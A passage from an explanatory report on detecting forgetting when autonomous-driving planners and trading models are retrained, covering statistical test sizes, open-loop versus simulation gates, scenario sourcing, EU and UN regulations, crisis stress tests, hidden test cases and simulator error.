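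A second round of tests works better. The developer runs another 300 variations of every event with at least one failure, or about 15,000 runs for the 50 events. An event with a real failure rate of 10% will then produce about 30 failures, compared with about three for an event that failed the first round only by chance.

Average scores need large panels as well. The limits mentioned earlier for ContinualDrive's 56 scenarios, about 0.17 for PlanTF and 0.14 for Diffusion Planner, are the changes that a test would detect 80% of the time. A drop of 0.17 is equivalent to the score falling from 1 to 0 in nine or ten scenarios. To detect a change of 0.05, Li and colleagues would need about 630 scenarios for PlanTF and 440 for Diffusion Planner. They sort results into better, worse and no detectable change, and point out that no detectable change doesn't mean that two versions are equal. A developer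 who assumes it does could test a much worse version on a small suite and still approve it.

### Approving updates on recorded data

Open-loop tests are easy to run because the developer only compares the model's planned path with a recorded one. In ContinualDrive, a release gate that approved every version with a smaller path error than the deployed checkpoint's would have let through 6 of PlanTF's 12 final versions. A gate using a second measure of path error would also have approved six, five of them the same. All seven versions that passed at least one gate scored lower than the deployed checkpoint in simulation, three of them by more than the test's uncertainty.

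Four of the six versions that passed the first gate came from the reverse order, in which the planner trained last on the junction group it had learned before deployment. The other two used replay. Path errors probably fell in all six because they had trained on similar scenes recently or repeatedly, but their driving didn't improve.

Two versions passed a stricter gate, which required a statistically clear reduction in path error. Each version's driving score had fallen by 0.074, a drop too small to confirm with 56 scenarios.

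Path error was also a poor guide to individual cases. Among the scenarios that the deployed PlanTF had passed, later versions failed 34% of those in which the path error had improved and 42% of those in which it hadn't, a difference that chance could explain. An open-loop gate would also have wrongly rejected one adapter update that increased the path error on the other groups by 1.56 metres but raised their driving score by 0.226, with 13 more passes and no losses.

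Open-loop tests flagged all the collapses of Diffusion Planner. Li and colleagues recommend using these tests to detect collapse and simulation to judge whether an update is better. A developer could run the open-loop tests first to discard the worst candidates with little compute.

### Where a driving library gets its cases

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, divides scenarios into nominal, critical and failure types. Nominal scenarios involve ordinary traffic, and failure scenarios involve a broken component. Critical scenarios include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", which is close to the definition of a tail event.

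Fleet logs are the most obvious source of scenarios. Developers can search them for hard braking, collisions and human takeovers, and *In the Driver's Seat* recommends adding such events to the regression tests. But a library that grows only from failures leaves out scenes the model has always handled well and could forget after an update. For example, if the model has slowed for people on the hard shoulder since its first version, that scene has never caused a failure, so nobody has added it. Developers therefore also have to collect severe scenes that the deployed checkpoint handles well.

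The European Commission requires automated vehicles to record events such as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, but when the storage in the vehicle is full, new data overwrite the oldest. The company has to copy a rare event to its library before that happens. Each record must identify the software version in use at the time, which would help an investigator establish whether an earlier version could handle the event.

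Crash reports can add events that no fleet car has recorded, although someone usually has to reconstruct the positions and speeds. Experts can also write cases from rules. For automated parking, for example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the tester to place the smallest road user that the car can detect at up to eight positions on its path, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and in the centre of a parking space. This test doesn't require a recorded event, but it covers only the positions that the experts thought of.

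Random search can find others. A program called DriveFuzz varies scenes until the driving software fails. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from one of those failures, identifies its root cause and generates a family of related scenes for engineers to rerun after an update. The difficulty is changing the scene without changing the fault. Suppose a car hits a cyclist because it lost track of him when a van passed between them. A useful variation can change the road and the van, but the van must still hide the cyclist. If the car instead hits him because it skids, the collision looks similar but the scene tests a different fault. The method therefore examines what happened inside the software during the run, as well as whether the car failed.

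A developer can't test every combination of features, because five features of the breakdown with five values each, such as the person's distance from the lane and the car's speed, give 3,125 scenes, and a sixth makes it 15,625. The most informative scenes are those the deployed checkpoint only just passes, because a small loss of skill shows up there first. The developer can also record the margin by which the car passes each test. If the car used to leave three metres of clearance and now leaves 2.1, it still meets the two-metre requirement, but its margin has fallen from one metre to 0.1.

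### What the rules require after a software change

Vehicle regulators mostly examine how a manufacturer manages updates. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a systematic process for managing software updates, and the EU uses compliance with it to show that update procedures for automated vehicles are effective. The definition of a software update in a copy of the regulation on Glama includes changed configuration parameters, which presumably covers retrained weights. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the closest international standard is ISO 24089, on software update engineering.

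The UN's draft Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, takes a similar approach. The forum for vehicle regulation voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative told the forum in March that the draft relies more on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

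Scenarios are part of that evidence. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes provisions under which manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios, set targets for covering the vehicle's operating conditions and show that they have met them. Foretellix sells tools for this purpose, so it benefits from a strict reading. None of the provisions it quotes requires a manufacturer to count the cases a model passed before an update and fails afterward. Good coverage doesn't replace that count, because even when a suite covers every listed condition, a model can pass 95% of it before and after an update but fail different cases each time.

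Another provision could discourage repeated testing. When a manufacturer seeks a new approval to distinguish software for cars already on the road from software for new ones, UN guidelines summarised by GlobalAutoRegs and the EU's 2022 rules both favour avoiding duplicate tests where possible. Skipping tests makes sense for parts that the update can't affect, but a developer who retrained a planner on motorway logs can't treat the old junction tests as duplicates, because interference may have changed what the model does at junctions.

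China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a Chinese delegate had described the planned rules as more detailed than the global draft they build on. NHTSA asked for public comments on the global draft, partly to consider how it might relate to future US action.

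Regulators are still discussing models that keep learning. Japan has collected views from governments and industry on end-to-end driving, in which one learned system handles everything from sensor data to driving, and retraining was one of the topics. GlobalAutoRegs records a common view that Regulation No. 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that they need no special treatment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate proposal dated November 2026 would have manufacturers set up an AI management system that includes controlling changes and monitoring in operation. The UN working group on AI plans to submit its reference document in June 2027.

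These rules let manufacturers design tests that suit their own systems, and no regulator could list the severe cases for every city. The weakness is that a manufacturer can follow a sound process without checking a particular rare case after an update.

### Crisis tests for trading models

Many financial stress tests revalue today's portfolio under a shock without changing the positions. Such a test can miss forgetting because it leaves out how the model would react to the shock. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each hold $100 million of bonds, and prices fall by 2 points and then by another 8. The usual test gives a loss of $10 million for both. But if the old version sells half its bonds after the first fall, it loses $6 million, and if the new one buys half as many again, it loses $14 million. The firm has to let both versions trade during the test to see this difference.

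The simplest stress test is to replay a recorded crisis. The firm gives both versions the prices from autumn 2008 in order and compares their trades. A version might pass if it loses less than 5% of the fund's capital and stays within its position limits. Some of today's bonds didn't exist then, so the firm has to substitute similar ones that did. As in the four-version test, it should also keep the exact recording out of training.

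A firm can simulate a crisis that has no precedent with a hypothetical shock, for example by tripling all the gaps between buying and selling prices or making every bond fall at once. If it chooses each number separately, it may create a market that couldn't exist, such as one with panic prices and calm trading volumes, and a model's strange reaction to that market would prove little. Enlarging the moves of a real crisis by half keeps them roughly consistent with each other. EU bank-capital rules also start from history for risk factors with little price data. One method described by the European Commission derives the extreme shock from levels observed during a stress period, if there are enough observations.

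Simulated markets add the effect of the model's own orders on prices, as in Fernández Vicente's experiment with competing market makers. In a squeeze, a version that tries to sell everything at once may push prices down before it finishes. The result depends on how the simulated traders behave, so the firm should repeat the test under several assumptions. If the new version does worse under all of them, the decline is probably real.

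### A legal benchmark that forgets

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), as adopted, requires firms that trade by algorithm to check once a year that their systems can withstand "increased order flows or market stresses". It specifies two stress tests, one at twice the highest number of messages sent and received in the previous six months, and the other at twice the highest trading volume in the same period.

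The benchmark is therefore itself a sliding window. Suppose a firm normally handles at most 1 million messages a day, and a crisis brings 5 million. Shortly afterwards, the test requires a capacity of 10 million. Once the crisis is more than six months old, the requirement falls to 2 million, less than half the crisis volume. If the firm has since cut its capacity to save money, it can pass the test and still fail in a repeat of the crisis.

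The EU rules for trading venues, reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, use a longer period and start from the highest number of messages in the previous five years. Even so, a record set in March 2020 would have dropped out of that period in March 2025, just before the shock that April. A firm or venue can easily prevent this by also using the highest number it has ever handled as a minimum.

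The volume tests check whether the systems can handle the traffic, not whether the model trades sensibly. A system can process 10 million messages without delay while it keeps buying bonds as their prices fall. The wider requirement to withstand market stresses could cover a test of the model's decisions, but the firm decides how to design it.

The timing of the annual assessment also limits its usefulness, because a firm that retrains monthly can put twelve versions into service between two assessments. The European Commission lists separate articles of the regulation on test methods, test environments and the controlled deployment of algorithms. A pass-to-fail comparison would fit better under those articles than in the annual assessment.

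### Training to the test

A developer who knows the suite can end up fitting the model to it, even without training on the test cases. Suppose a firm uses 59 cases because 59 clean runs rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence. It trains 20 candidates, each of which really fails 5% of such cases. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes all 59 is

$$1-\left(1-0.95^{59}\right)^{20}\approx 63\%.$$

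The firm releases that candidate, and the clean result means very little. To allow for 20 attempts, it would need about 117 cases.

The usual solution is to hide test cases from the developers. A separate team keeps the cases and tells the developers only whether the model passed. Li and colleagues recommend reserving at least one group of scenes only for evaluation, as they did with high-speed driving. Similarly, under the EU's parking rules, the approval authority sets the pass criteria and may demand scenarios beyond the published list.

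Hidden cases become less useful over time, however, because developers learn something about the hidden set each time a candidate fails, and they eventually have to see the case to repair the fault. The separate team can then move that case to the known suite and replace it with a new variation of the same event. This is possible with very few recordings, since the hidden part can be the person's position, the weather or the kind of car. Developers who use library cases for replay most need to keep known and hidden cases separate, because the model will have trained on the library cases thousands of times.

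Publishing the suite does let outsiders check whether the cases are severe enough and compare different versions or companies on the same test. A published suite with hidden variations keeps most of both benefits.

### Keeping old cases without keeping old answers

A fixed test suite gradually goes out of date as roads get new signs, cars get new sensors, and exchanges introduce trading halts. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which describes release tests for applications built on language models, calls the resulting gap between tests and real conditions "test drift". Its remedy is to add cases from real use, from releases that failed the tests, and from deliberate attempts to break the system.

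Adding new cases to a stress test suite does no harm, but using them to replace old ones can let forgetting go undetected. If a firm draws both its training data and its crisis tests from the last five years, a funding squeeze drops out of both once it is more than five years old. The model may then start to forget the squeeze when no test covers it. The test set therefore needs to cover a longer period than the training set.

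A better rule is to remove a case only when someone can explain why its right answer has changed and the answer can't be corrected. The crash from before trading halts can stay in the suite with the halts added. An old camera recording may be unusable with a new sensor, but a simulator can rebuild the scene from the positions and speeds.

If the developer judges versions by the percentage of cases lost, the limit becomes looser as the suite grows. Five lost cases are 5% of a suite of 100 but 0.5% of a suite of 1,000, so a 1% limit would block the update with the smaller suite and allow it with the larger one. A separate limit for rare events, as suggested earlier for negative flips, avoids this.

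### Errors in the simulator

All the clean-run figures above describe the model's behaviour in the simulator. If the simulated person reflects more light than a real one, the model may pass all 300 variations and still fail to detect someone on the road.

Running both versions in the same simulator removes some of this error, because a mistake that affects both equally doesn't change the comparison. But the comparison can also miss a skill that the update erased. Suppose the deployed checkpoint recognises people at night partly by the glint of a reflective strip, which the simulator doesn't show. The checkpoint then fails a simulated case that it would handle on the road. If the update erases that skill, both versions fail in simulation, so no pass-to-fail case appears. Before relying on a simulated scene, the developer should check that the deployed checkpoint behaves in it as it did in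 the original recording.

The way a test simulates other road users can also cause errors. If they only repeat their recorded movements, a car behind won't brake when the updated model slows earlier than the human driver did. In ContinualDrive, Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.005 above the deployed checkpoint in this setting, but 0.044 below it when other vehicles followed a simple formula for keeping their distance. The ranking depended on the setting, although both differences are too small to confirm with 56 scenarios.

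A June 2026 proposal for the global rules would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and where it falls short, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance on the rules also covers the credibility of simulations. Under the provisions Foretellix quotes, assessors consider simulation, track tests and road tests together. To check the simulated breakdown, a company could put a dummy beside a parked car on a test track at night and run both versions past it. A few such runs can show whether the simulator gets the scene roughly right, though they can't establish a low failure rate.

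### Events that nobody has listed

A test suite can't detect the loss of a skill that none of its cases requires. The EU's rules require a vehicle to cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios, and the manufacturer has to decide which scenarios those are. Coverage targets don't solve this, because they measure how many conditions the tests reach out of a set that has already been described.

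A developer can still look for changes without knowing in advance which event matters or labelling the right answers. The developer runs both versions on a large collection of old logs and randomly generated scenes, and people review the scenes where the versions' outputs differ most. Suppose 10 million logged scenes contain 100 breakdowns, and the outputs differ strongly in 10,000 scenes, including all the breakdowns. A reviewer who looks at 500 of those 10,000 scenes at random will see about five breakdowns. A reviewer who looks at 500 random scenes from the whole collection has about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one.

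This works only if the old logs still exist and contain the event, or if random generation happens to produce it. The reviewer also has to recognise the better answer. That's easy when one version of a driving model passes close to a person at full speed, but when two trading models respond differently to an invented market, the firm may have no way to tell which is right. The firm can then limit the size of the new model's positions in such markets until it has better evidence.
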